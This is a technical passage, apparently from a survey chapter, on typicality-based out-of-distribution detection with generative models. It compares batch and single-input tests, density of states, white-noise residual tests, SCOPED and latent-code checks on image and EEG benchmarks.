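2. Draw K batches of M inputs from the held-back examples, with replacement. For each batch, compute the average negative log-likelihood and its absolute difference from Ĥ.
3. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of those K differences.
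4. For a new batch x₁, …, x_M, compute

ε̂ = | (1/M) [−log p(x₁) − … − log p(x_M)] − Ĥ |

and flag the batch if ε̂ is above the threshold.

This repeated sampling from one dataset is called bootstrapping. The first three steps happen before deployment, so testing a new batch requires only M likelihood calculations and a sum, but each batch size needs its own threshold. The held-back examples matter because a model may fit its training data too closely. New normal inputs then score slightly worse than Ĥ, and the threshold has to allow for the difference.

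Nalisnick and colleagues used K = 50 and found that larger values made little difference. With only 50 values, the 99th percentile lies between the two largest, so the expected false-alarm rate is 2% or 3% rather than exactly 1%. They measured rates from 0% to 5%.

### Why averaging helps

Averaging the log-density over M inputs divides its random variation by √M but leaves the average gap between two sources unchanged. Suppose healthy pump readings follow a 100-dimensional standard Gaussian and faulty ones have a standard deviation of 0.9 instead of 1. The log-density of faulty records is on average 9.5 nats higher than that of healthy records, which has a standard deviation of about 7 nats. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the two-sided rule detects 29% of single faulty records, 53% of faulty pairs, 91% of faulty batches of five and 99.7% of faulty batches of ten.

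*An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for the best possible test: it begins to detect a difference between two distributions when the number of inputs times their divergence D, in nats, reaches about 1. For these faulty records D is 1.04 nats, so even one record carries some evidence. A fault with a tenth of that divergence would need about ten records, and a test that uses only average likelihood may need more.

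The gain from batching depends on the whole batch coming from one source. If half of a record's 100 values are filled in with averages, the two-sided rule flags the record more than 98% of the time when it is tested alone, but flags a batch of that record and nine healthy ones only about 21% of the time. A record with ten filled-in values is flagged about 12% of the time alone, while a batch of ten such records is flagged about 64% of the time. An engineer should therefore batch records by pump rather than by day.

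Some foreign sources escape at every batch size. As M grows, ε̂ approaches

| H(Q) + D(Q‖P) − H(P) |

where P is the model and Q the foreign source. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the test eventually detects Q unless Q's typical set lies inside the model's. They accept this limitation as reasonable, and note that a model with higher entropy has a larger typical set for foreign sources to hide in.

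The formula shows that a source Q goes undetected when its entropy is lower than P's by exactly its divergence from P. One example is a source that tosses the 75% coin 100 times and sorts the results. Its entropy is about 4.2 bits and its divergence from the coin is about 77 bits, which add up to the 81.1 bits of entropy in 100 ordinary tosses. A batch of a million sorted runs would therefore look as typical as a batch of a million ordinary ones.

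Laine and Tomlin (2020), in *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions*, bound how often the test misses a foreign source. For large M and a margin ε, a foreign batch passes with probability below

exp(−M(g − 3ε)) + 3ε

where g is the average negative log-likelihood of the foreign inputs minus the model's entropy. The bound is useful only if g is positive, meaning that foreign inputs score as less probable than normal ones. For house numbers under a CIFAR-10 model g is negative and the bound exceeds 1, so it gives no guarantee in the very case that prompted the test. The law of large numbers still ensures detection there, but without a rate.

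### Results on images

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, PixelCNN and a VAE on images of clothing, and Glow alone on three sets of colour photographs. They used half of each 10,000-image test sample to set the threshold and drew the batches from the other half, repeating this ten times with different splits. NotMNIST, one of the foreign datasets, contains letters in many typefaces.

| Model and training data | Foreign images | Flagged, batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
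|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, clothing | Digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, clothing | Letters | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, clothing | Digits | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, clothing | Letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| VAE, clothing | Digits | 37% | 94% | 96% |
| VAE, clothing | Letters | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, house numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
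| Glow, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | House numbers | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

The false alarm rate was at most 2% for the colour photographs and between 1% and 5% for clothing. Under the CIFAR-10 model, the test caught every batch of ten house numbers, a large improvement over a one-sided test, which would have passed nearly all the house numbers.

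The 42% detection rate for pairs is surprisingly low, given that house numbers score about 3,300 bits above CIFAR-10 photographs on average. The photographs' own scores must vary widely. If they roughly follow a bell curve, the test flags a pair only when its mean score is at least about 1.8 single-image standard deviations from the photographs' average. A 42% detection rate then suggests a standard deviation of more than 1,000 nats, compared with 39 nats for a Gaussian with as many dimensions. Measured by log-likelihood, the typical set of single photographs is therefore a very thick shell, and a detector needs several images to get a stable average.

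Nalisnick and colleagues compared their test with five others. Two use the same likelihoods as their test. Student's t-test checks whether the batch and the training data have the same average, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the whole distributions. Maximum mean discrepancy and kernelized Stein discrepancy also use the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the input, so they reflect which pixels matter as well as the total score. The fifth test measures the radius of a flow's latent code.

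The t-test did almost exactly as well as the typicality test. It flagged 44% of house-number pairs under the CIFAR-10 model and 67% of batches of ten letters under the Glow model of clothing. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flagged no pairs, but it did best on the hardest colour comparison, where it flagged 89% of batches of 25 CIFAR-10 images under the ImageNet model. The gradient methods were often worse on digits and needed too much computation to run on the colour photographs.

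### Where the test fails

PixelCNN gave letters and clothing almost identical likelihoods, so the test flagged letters less often than new clothing. Larger batches cannot help when the average likelihoods match. Maximum mean discrepancy, used with the same PixelCNN, detected every batch of ten letters, so the batches did contain enough information to distinguish letters from clothing.

The results for letters also differ between the three models. The test flagged 1% of batches of ten letters with PixelCNN, 69% with Glow and 100% with the VAE. If all three models had learned the true density of clothing, letters would be equally typical under each, so at least some of the models must be wrong.

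CIFAR-100 was nearly as difficult for Glow trained on CIFAR-10. Even with 150 images per batch, the test flagged only about 20% of batches. The two datasets' average log-likelihoods are probably very close. A 20% detection rate at this batch size corresponds to a gap of about a seventh of a standard deviation, and with that gap a test would need roughly 750 images per batch to catch 90% of batches. Nalisnick and colleagues instead attribute the result to their consistency condition, saying that CIFAR-10 is a subset of CIFAR-100. But the two datasets have different classes, and even if CIFAR-100 did contain CIFAR-10, their proof excludes the opposite case, in which the normal set contains the foreign one.

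The worst case was Glow trained on celebrity faces. The likelihoods of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs peaked at nearly the same value as those of faces. Their average was even closer to Ĥ than that of new faces, so no threshold could reject the CIFAR photographs and accept the faces. Kirichenko and colleagues state more generally that the test cannot detect foreign data whose likelihoods are distributed like those of normal data.

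Zhang, Liu and colleagues reran the test in 2020 and found more such cases. Their CIFAR-10 figures come from a Glow model that earlier researchers released, and they trained the other models themselves. The last column of the table shows the results of their own method, which uses the latent codes instead of the likelihood.

| Normal data | Foreign data | AUROC of typicality test, batches of 5 | Batches of 10 | Latent-code method, batches of 10 |
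|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers and faces, mixed | 0.608 | 0.528 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers, contrast doubled | 0.335 | 0.272 | 1.000 |
| Clothing | Letters | 0.775 | 0.871 | 1.000 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.072 | 0.017 | 1.000 |

The test detects batches of house numbers and batches of faces, but does little better than guessing on batches that mix the two. House numbers score above CIFAR-10 photographs and faces score below them, so the differences cancel in the average. Larger batches make this worse because the differences cancel more completely. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test should be less vulnerable because it compares the whole distribution of scores, which here falls into two groups.

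Doubling the contrast of house-number images lowers their likelihoods to the level of CIFAR-10 images, and the typicality test then ranks batches of them as more normal than real CIFAR-10 batches. An adversary could make this change without access to the model.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues warn that the comparison with faces may be unfair. They could not get Glow to give new faces the same likelihoods as the faces it was trained on. The test measures distance from the training average, so new faces looked abnormal for reasons unrelated to CIFAR-10. Calculating that average, Ĥ, from held-back examples would remove this error, but not the overlap that Nalisnick and colleagues also saw.

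The latent-code method splits each code in the batch into pieces to get more data, fits a Gaussian to the pieces, and measures its divergence from the standard Gaussian. It therefore detects wrong averages and correlations between coordinates as well as a wrong overall spread. Its AUROC is still only about 0.7 on CIFAR-100 with batches of 200, which its authors attribute to a poor fit by Glow.

More recent comparisons, including *The Signal in the Noise* and *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (Bomatter and Gouk, 2026), apply the typicality score to one input at a time and so lose the benefit of averaging over a batch.

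### Distance from the centre in latent space

A well-fitted flow maps a normal image to a latent code of d Gaussian numbers, which lies at a distance of about √d from the origin. A detector can therefore check this distance instead of the likelihood. Choi and colleagues proposed this in 2018 for single images, scoring each image by how far its code lies from the sphere of radius √d. Nalisnick and colleagues adapted the method to batches and set the threshold by bootstrap.

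For batches of ten and Glow models, the two tests flagged these shares:

| Trained on | Foreign images | Typicality test | Latent radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Digits | 100% | 0% |
| Clothing | Letters | 69% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 100% | 19% |
| ImageNet | House numbers | 100% | 2% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 20% | 15% |

The radius check missed digits at every batch size, even though it applies the Gaussian shell argument most literally. One reason is that the log-likelihood of an image has two parts, the log-density of its code and a term for how much the flow stretches space around the image. The radius depends only on the first part. Laine and Tomlin point out that checking the radius is the same as checking typicality only if the flow preserves volume, which Glow does not.

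The other reason is that the codes of normal images lie inside the shell, as Choi and colleagues found for CIFAR-10. Their radius check was perfect only on random noise. Its AUROC was 0.744 for house numbers, 0.229 for faces and 0.123 for small ImageNet pictures. The last two values mean that the faces and ImageNet pictures were usually closer to the theoretical shell than the normal images were.

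Deliberate manipulation would defeat the method even if the flow fitted well. Zhang, Liu and colleagues took a Glow model trained on clothing images, with 768-dimensional codes, encoded foreign images, and rescaled each code to a radius of exactly √768, or about 27.7. The decoded pictures looked much like the originals. The shell therefore contains codes for recognizable foreign images, although a random sample practically never lands on one. Radius is only one of the 768 numbers needed to specify a code, so a code can have the right length but point in a direction that normal codes never take.

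### Whether success supports the typical-set explanation

The test flags a batch when its average log-likelihood is far enough from the training average, and a badly fitted model can produce that difference as easily as a well-fitted one. The test's success therefore doesn't confirm that house numbers lie in a dense region outside the model's typical set. Suppose the true density of CIFAR-10 is zero at every house number, as Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath believe, and Glow's high likelihoods there are an error. The average for house numbers would still be 3,300 bits from the training average, and the test would still flag every batch of ten.

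The t-test's results support the same conclusion. The test checks only whether two samples have the same average score and doesn't use a typical set. Nearly any score that differs between the sources would work. Pixels vary less in house-number images than in CIFAR-10 images, so the average contrast of a batch would probably distinguish them too, without a generative model.

The choice of entropy estimate is more revealing. The typical set of a model is defined by the model's own entropy, which one can estimate by averaging over samples that the model generates. Nalisnick and colleagues tried this first and found that it usually detected less:

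| Glow trained on | Foreign images | Batch size | Entropy from training data | Entropy from the model's samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Letters | 10 | 69% | 0% |
| Clothing | Letters | 25 | 100% | 0% |
| ImageNet | House numbers | 2 | 78% | 29% |
| ImageNet | House numbers | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 25 | 74% | 73% |

The two estimates would agree if the models fitted their data perfectly, so the difference on letters is evidence of misfit. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this difference mostly to the wider spread of likelihoods among the model's samples, and expect better models to reduce it. The version that currently works best measures distance from the average of real data, so it tests for a change in the data rather than for membership of the model's typical set. However, the sample-based version catches all batches of ten house numbers under the ImageNet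 model, so the typical-set account describes that model correctly.

Laine and Tomlin measured how much misfit can distort a typical set when the true distribution is known. They used a mixture of 20 well-separated Gaussians in 100 dimensions as the true distribution and trained five models of exactly the same form from different starting points. Each model used only about 12 of its 20 components, so some components had to stretch across the empty space between clusters.

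Each model's typical set, with the margin chosen to hold about 95% of the model's own samples, accepted 93% to 96% of true samples, so an engineer who checked only the false-alarm rate would see nothing wrong. But only 34% to 43% of the models' samples were typical of the true distribution. The rest came mostly from regions where real data never occur, and a typicality test based on one of these models would accept them. Switching from a density threshold to a typicality test does not correct this kind of error, because the model assigns ordinary likelihoods to those regions.

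The proposed remedy is to accept an input only if it is typical under all five models. About 40% of the models' pooled samples passed, and 94.8% of those were typical of the true distribution. The combined rule also accepted 96.6% of true samples. It works here because the models put their excess probability in different places. It may work less well for image models, because different Glow models seem to share most of their error.

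## Typicality tests on single inputs

The batch test of Nalisnick and colleagues uses several inputs from one source, but an engineer often has only one record and must decide whether to trust it before the next arrives. The test can run on a single input, but the decision then depends entirely on one log-likelihood, however widely log-likelihoods vary among normal inputs.

A bound from Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, shows how much this matters. Let p be the true distribution of normal data, q the fitted model and s the number of inputs in the batch. A normal batch falls outside a typical set with margin ε with probability at most

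[ D(p‖q)² + Var(log q)/s ] / ε²

Maximum-likelihood training is meant to reduce only the first term, the squared divergence between the truth and the model. The second term shrinks as the batch grows, so it stays at its full size for a single input.

The results for pairs of house numbers suggested that the log-likelihoods of CIFAR-10 photographs under Glow have a standard deviation of more than 1,000 nats. If the standard deviation is 1,000 nats and the model fits perfectly, the bound guarantees a 5% false-alarm rate for single photographs only if the margin is at least about 4,500 nats. A test with that margin would accept single house numbers, because their log-likelihoods are only about 2,300 nats from the average. For batches of ten, the margin drops to about 1,400 nats, so the test would reject house numbers. The bound is loose, and if the log-likelihoods followed a bell curve, a margin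 of 2,000 nats would be enough for single photographs, but that is only about 300 nats less than the house numbers' distance from the average.

No general theorem guarantees a narrower spread. Wang and colleagues know of concentration results only for stationary ergodic sources and for log-concave distributions, which have a single peak, as a Gaussian does. The distribution of photographs of frogs and trucks probably fits neither description.

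### The white-noise test

Wang and colleagues get around the shortage of images by treating the pixels of one image as the sample. They read its 3,072 values in order, predict each value from the earlier ones, and compute the residual

Rₜ = (xₜ − E[xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁]) / σₜ

where σₜ is the standard deviation of the prediction error on normal data. If the predictions are right, the residuals of normal images have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with one another. Statisticians call such a sequence white noise. Foreign images leave patterns in the residuals because the model doesn't know how to predict them. For example, a face is easier to make out in the residuals of a model trained on CIFAR-10 than in those of a model trained on faces.

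The test measures leftover correlation with the Box–Pierce statistic,

Q = d (ρ̂₁² + ρ̂₂² + … + ρ̂_L²)

where d is the number of values and ρ̂ₗ is the average product of residuals that are l places apart. For independent Gaussian residuals, Q follows roughly a chi-square distribution with L degrees of freedom, so it is close to L. A larger Q means a more abnormal image.

For images, Wang and colleagues keep only the lags that connect a pixel to those directly below it. In a 32×32 colour image these are multiples of 96, and there are 12 of them up to the maximum lag of 1,200. White noise therefore gives a Q of about 12, with a standard deviation of about 5. A correlation of 0.1 at one of those lags adds about 31, which puts the image more than six standard deviations above the usual value. Such a weak correlation can raise Q this much because it repeats over thousands of pixel values.

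The test requires correct predictions but not a correct density, so it should be less sensitive to a bad fit. Wang and colleagues compared it with one-sided and two-sided likelihood tests, using deep models that predict pixels one at a time. In the last column, a linear predictor replaces the deep model, which amounts to fitting a plain Gaussian.

| Normal data | Foreign data | AUROC, one-sided | Two-sided | White noise | White noise, linear predictor |
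|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Faces | House numbers | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| TinyImageNet | House numbers | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

With CIFAR-10 as normal and faces as foreign, the two-sided test does worse than the one-sided test, with an AUROC of 0.77 against 0.88. Faces mostly have lower likelihoods than CIFAR-10 photographs under this model, so a low likelihood is the right sign of a foreign image. The two-sided test also flags the simplest normal photographs because their likelihoods are too high, and these false alarms lower its AUROC.

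The linear predictor does surprisingly well, given that a plain Gaussian's likelihood fails badly on house numbers. Wang and colleagues conclude that a failed likelihood test doesn't prove the model is bad, since the same model can support a good test. They also conclude that the benchmarks are too easy, because a linear predictor can exploit only low-level differences in texture.

They therefore built a harder comparison from CIFAR-100, removing every class that overlaps with CIFAR-10. With the deep pixel model, the white-noise test scored 0.58 and the two-sided test 0.57, both close to guessing. The white-noise test reached 0.84 when applied to the part of an image that a VAE fails to reconstruct, while the two-sided test scored 0.55 with the same VAE.

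Wang and colleagues' white-noise test can reject inputs that a typicality test accepts, although they present it as a generalization of typicality. Suppose the squares of the first two residuals sum to 2, and every later residual equals the one two places before it. The average square is then exactly 1, so a test of the sequence's radius always accepts the sequence. The white-noise test rejects it because residuals two places apart are identical.

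### Density of states estimation

Morningstar and colleagues keep the likelihood but add other statistics. They borrow the term "density of states" from physics, where it describes how many configurations of a system share a given value of some quantity, such as energy. Their detector computes several statistics for each training image, fits a smooth density to the values of each statistic, and adds up the log-densities of a new image's statistics. It treats an image as abnormal if its statistics have values that are rare among normal images. A second version fits a one-class support vector machine to all the statistics jointly.

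If the log-likelihood is the only statistic, the detector is nearly the same as the typicality test, but it doesn't assume that normal values cluster around their average. For the machine that tosses either a fair coin or a 90% coin, the fitted density has two peaks, so the detector would accept both kinds of sequence. A narrow typical set accepts almost no sequences of either kind.

For Glow, Morningstar and colleagues use three statistics: the log-likelihood and its two parts, the log-density of the latent code and the stretching term. Differences in the two parts can cancel when they are added. If normal images average −4,000 for the code and +10,000 for the stretching, while foreign images average −4,500 and +10,500, both have an average log-likelihood of 6,000. A test that uses only the log-likelihood then cannot distinguish them by their average.

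This happens when a Glow model trained on faces is given CIFAR-10 photographs. Nalisnick and colleagues had attributed the failure on this pair to a limitation of deep generative models, but plotting the two parts individually separates the datasets. The table gives AUROC values for single images.

| Normal data | Foreign data | One-sided likelihood | Typicality | Density of states, summed | Density of states, joint |
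|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.861 | 0.949 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.914 | 0.848 | 0.976 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 0.794 | 0.754 | 0.914 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.569 | 0.571 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.988 | 0.962 |

Typicality again does worse than the one-sided test when foreign images score low, as faces and ImageNet photographs do here. Density of states beats both tests on those images, but barely improves on guessing for CIFAR-100. It also reaches at most 0.533 on upside-down CIFAR-10 photographs, which a person would spot immediately.

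The detector can tolerate some poorly chosen statistics. Morningstar and colleagues tested this with images of clothing as normal data and images of digits as foreign data. Adding 10,000 statistics that were pure random noise lowered the AUROC by only about 1%. Adding about 80 misleading statistics, which always gave foreign images the most normal possible value, lowered it by the same amount. However, digits are easy for this detector to identify as foreign, with an AUROC of 0.998 before the additions, and fewer added statistics would be enough to hide a weaker signal.

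The method is usually grouped with typicality tests, but it is also a density threshold, applied to three numbers instead of 3,072. In a three-dimensional Gaussian, the log-density at the mode is only 1.5 nats above the average log-density of samples, so density and typicality hardly conflict. The method's performance depends mostly on which three numbers are chosen.

### Gradients of the log-likelihood

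Another family of tests looks at how quickly the log-likelihood changes around an input. Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, describe a score called approximate mass, which is the length of the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the input:

‖∂ log p(x) / ∂x‖

A steep gradient of the log-density can indicate a narrow spike, where the density is high but the total probability is small. For a standard Gaussian, however, the gradient at x is −x, so its length is the distance from the centre, which is 0 at the mode and about 10 for typical samples in 100 dimensions. A test that rejects only steep gradients would therefore accept the mode. The gradient can indicate typicality only if the test also rejects gradients that are too small.

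Viviers and colleagues combine this score with the log-likelihood to detect changes in how a picture was taken, such as noise, blur or a different camera, when the subject stays the same. Their flow models only the fine detail of an image, given a blurred copy of it. This design follows from the finding that flows mostly learn local pixel patterns, which is a drawback for recognizing objects but useful for finding a faulty sensor.

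*Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) takes the gradient with respect to the model's parameters instead. It measures the gradient's length in each layer and fits a joint density to those lengths, much as density of states does with its statistics. The method beats the typicality test for most of the pairs of models and image datasets tried.

Gradients with respect to parameters also avoid the objection that density depends on the units. A change of coordinates adds a term to the log-likelihood, but the term doesn't involve the model's parameters, so it vanishes from this gradient. The gradient with respect to the input can still change with the coordinates.

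### SCOPED

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, bring gradients and typicality together in diffusion models. These networks generate images by removing noise step by step, and in learning to do so they learn the gradient of the log-density, known as the score. SCOPED divides the squared length of the score by the curvature of the log-density:

T(x) = ‖∇ log p(x)‖² / κ(x)

where κ(x) is minus the sum of the second derivatives of log p along each coordinate. Averaged over samples from p, the numerator and the denominator are equal, so Barkley and colleagues expect T to be close to 1 for typical inputs. For a standard Gaussian, T is ‖x‖²/d, which is 1 on the shell and 0 at the centre.

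In practice T isn't reliably 1 for normal images, so the method fits a density to the values of T on normal data and rejects images whose values are rare. It does this at two noise levels, one almost clean and one where about 95% of the signal remains, and keeps the more abnormal of the two results. Estimating the curvature with random projections takes about as much compute as one more pass through the network. The test takes about four passes in total, whereas earlier diffusion-based detectors need between 10 and 10,000.

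SCOPED averaged an AUROC of 0.892 over nine pairs of image datasets. On the same pairs, single-image typicality averaged 0.832 and density of states 0.928, both with Glow, while the plain likelihood of a diffusion model averaged 0.652. SCOPED improves most on typicality when faces are the normal data and CIFAR-10 images are the anomalies (0.925 against 0.634). It does worse than typicality when CIFAR-10 is the normal data and house numbers are the anomalies (0.814 against 0.870).

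It is doubtful that SCOPED tests membership of a typical set, because its diffusion model was trained only on faces, even for the experiments where CIFAR-10 or house numbers are the normal data. In those experiments, the density in T is not the density of normal data, and the detector compares the face model's outputs on different datasets.

Barkley and colleagues also multiply T by the sign of the sum of the score's components, which depends on whether slightly brightening every pixel would raise or lower the density. The definition of typicality does not require this step. At the noise levels they chose, it raised the average AUROC from 0.870 to 0.892, but the changes for individual dataset pairs were much larger. The AUROC rose from 0.602 to 0.924 for faces against CIFAR-10 and fell from 0.863 to 0.468 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

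The theory fares better on simulated robots. Barkley and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the movements of a humanoid robot that had learned to stand. T stayed close to 1 for new data of the same kind but was higher and more scattered for a walking robot, and SCOPED separated standing from walking perfectly. It also perfectly told apart robots that had learned the same task but started from different random points, so an engineer who considers those robots equally normal would get many false alarms.

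### Checks on the latent code

Testing only the radius of a flow's latent code can miss unusual codes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*, Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022) point out that in five dimensions the code (√5, 0, 0, 0, 0) has the expected radius, although its first coordinate is very unlikely. They use the radius only as a supplement. Their detector encodes an image, moves the code toward the shell of expected radius by an amount that grows with the square of its distance from the shell, and decodes it. The score is the difference between the original image and the decoded one. Numerical errors make even an unmoved code decode imperfectly, and Osada and colleagues expect these errors to be larger for out-of-distribution images, so the score can be high even when the radius is as expected.

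*The Signal in the Noise* tests whether an image's latent values look like white noise, without using their radius or the likelihood. If a flow fits well, a normal image's 3,072 latent values should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The Anderson–Darling statistic checks the distribution by comparing the sorted values with the standard normal. A second statistic checks independence by measuring how evenly power is spread over frequencies, as the ratio of its standard deviation to its mean. This ratio is 1 for white noise, and repeated patterns raise it. The detector converts both statistics to percentiles among normal images and keeps the higher one.

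With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, this latent-noise test had an AUROC of 0.946 on house numbers, compared with 0.790 for typicality and 0.802 for density of states. On faces, the three tests scored 0.671, 0.421 and 0.432, respectively. Density of states scored only about 0.01 higher than typicality on each dataset, but it was clearly better with Glow, so its advantage depends on the model that supplies the statistics.

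The images that typicality ranked as most abnormal were mostly CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds. The test measures distance from the average likelihood, and CIFAR-10 contains both the highest and the lowest likelihoods in the comparison, so the test will reject the extremes of CIFAR-10 before it rejects any house-number image.

### Brain recordings

In August 2026, Bomatter and Gouk published a comparison on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. They trained a flow on two-second segments from 19 electrodes, then altered new segments in ways that could happen by accident in a hospital. They resampled the signal at the wrong rate, shuffled the electrodes, measured voltages against a different reference, or filtered out high or low frequencies. Each alteration had three versions, usually of increasing severity. The table shows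 the strongest version of four alterations and one of the reference changes, for recordings from Temple University Hospital.

| Alteration | One-sided likelihood | Typicality | Density of states | Latent noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled at 200 Hz instead of 100 Hz | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.989 |
| All electrodes shuffled | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.748 | 0.942 |
| Different reference electrode | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.987 | 0.998 |
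| Frequencies below 8 Hz removed | 0.367 | 0.546 | 0.544 | 0.872 |
| Frequencies above 15 Hz removed | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.990 |

Resampling and filtering make the signal simpler and raise its likelihood, so typicality detects them better than the one-sided test does. Shuffling and changing the reference lower the likelihood, and typicality detects them worse than the one-sided test in all six versions. The 100-dimensional Gaussian showed the same pattern.

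Averaged over all 15 versions, the AUROC was 0.52 for one-sided likelihood, 0.69 for typicality, 0.71 for density of states and 0.90 for the latent-noise test. On a second dataset from a hospital in Seoul, the averages were 0.51, 0.74, 0.84 and 0.91.

The unaltered segments with the highest likelihood were completely flat. A typicality test ranks them as highly abnormal, and this counts as a mistake in the benchmark because they belong to the normal data. A technician would probably want to know about a flat recording, so the benchmark may penalize the test unfairly here.

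Bomatter and Gouk also checked whether detection helps in practice. A classifier that distinguishes healthy from abnormal EEGs was right 80.5% of the time on unaltered segments, but 67.5% of the time when half of the segments had been resampled at 200 Hz. Rejecting the segments that the latent-noise test flagged raised its accuracy on the rest to 80.7%.

### How much typicality contributes

The definition of the typical set justifies only the move from a one-sided to a two-sided test. Any further improvement with the same model comes from other statistics. The table separates the effect of the two-sided test from that of the other statistics, for CIFAR-10 as normal data and for the averages over EEG alterations.

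| Comparison | Foreign data | Change in AUROC from a two-sided test | Further change from other statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | House numbers | +0.53 | +0.14 |
| Density of states, summed | House numbers | +0.81 | +0.10 |
| Latent noise | House numbers | +0.69 | +0.16 |
| White noise | Faces | −0.11 | +0.20 |
| Density of states, summed | Faces | −0.07 | +0.13 |
| Latent noise | Faces | −0.08 | +0.25 |
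| Latent noise | Altered EEG, Temple University | +0.17 | +0.21 |
| Latent noise | Altered EEG, Seoul | +0.23 | +0.17 |

Typicality accounts for most of the gain on house numbers, the case that made it popular. On faces it hurts detection, but the other statistics more than make up for the loss. The one-sided test on house numbers has an AUROC far below 0.5, so reversing its ranking would produce a large gain without any theory. With Glow, rejecting the highest likelihoods first would give an AUROC of 0.936, better than the typicality test's 0.870. The advantage of typicality is that the engineer doesn't have to know in advance whether abnormal inputs will have high or low likelihoods.

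Information theory offers some support for the extra statistics. Matching the average log-likelihood establishes only weak typicality, and strong typicality is impractical to check on raw pixels. A flow makes the check practical by turning the pixels into values that should all follow the same normal distribution. The Anderson–Darling check is then close to a test of strong typicality on a single image, and it would flag the code (√5, 0, 0, 0, 0) if the same imbalance ran through 3,072 coordinates.

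The test only works if the flow turns normal images into proper noise. In *The Signal in the Noise*, large patches of plain background stayed visible in the latent values of both CIFAR-10 photographs and images of house numbers. The detector therefore rejects some ordinary photographs of objects against a plain background, which the flow never learned to encode correctly.

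## Data concentrated on low-dimensional surfaces

A test that measures distance from the average log-likelihood works best when nearly all normal inputs have about the same log-likelihood. This is true of samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian, because nearly all of them lie in a thin shell. The log-likelihoods of photographs may differ more, because photographs might vary in only a few of the thousands of directions that pixel space allows, and some kinds might vary in far more directions than others.

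### Density on a thin surface

According to the manifold hypothesis, natural data lie on or near surfaces that have far fewer dimensions than the space around them. Suppose a camera on a circular track photographs a pump in constant light. Each 32×32 colour photograph is a point in 3,072-dimensional space, but the camera's position on the track determines all 3,072 values, so the photographs form a closed curve. The local intrinsic dimension of a point is the number of directions in which the data near it can vary. It is 1 on this curve and would be 2 if the brightness of the light also varied.

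Data that lie exactly on the curve have no density in the full space, because the curve has zero volume and no finite density on it could add up to a probability of 1. *Energy-based models for inverse imaging problems* (2025) makes the same point about Gaussian mixtures confined to a lower-dimensional subspace. The density rule and the typicality rule both need a density, so neither applies until someone chooses another measure of volume, such as length along the curve.

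A fitted model usually avoids the problem by giving the surface some thickness. Suppose the surface has m dimensions, the space has d, and the model spreads probability around the surface with standard deviation ε in each of the d − m remaining directions. The log-density on the surface then includes the term

(d − m) log(1/ε)

which grows without limit as ε shrinks. For m = 100 and d = 3,072, halving ε adds about 2,060 nats to the log-likelihood of every image on the surface. Doubling the probability of one kind of image adds only 0.69 nats, and only for that kind. A model can therefore gain far more likelihood by being sharp than by getting the frequencies right.

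Idealized images can have infinite density on a low-dimensional surface, but stored photographs cannot, because each pixel value has only 256 possible levels. Each possible image therefore has an ordinary probability, which cannot exceed 1. Researchers who want a density often add random noise one level wide to each pixel value, which gives the surface a minimum thickness. The resulting density can still be very high.

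Data concentrated near a low-dimensional surface can still have a typical set, because squashing a Gaussian shifts all its log-densities by the same amount. Problems arise when some normal data vary in more directions than others, or vary further in the same directions.

### A mixture with two scales

The simplest example has no thin surface at all. Half of the normal data come from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and half from a Gaussian with the same centre and standard deviation 2. In high dimensions the two groups form separate shells, so practically every sample has a log-density close to the average of its own group:

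−(d/2) log(2πeσ²) − log 2

where σ is the standard deviation of the group. In 3,072 dimensions this is about −4,360 nats for the narrow group and −6,489 for the wide one. The gap is d log 2, or 2,129 nats, while each group spreads by only about 39. The entropy is 5,424 nats, so the average log-density falls midway between the groups, 27 standard deviations from either.

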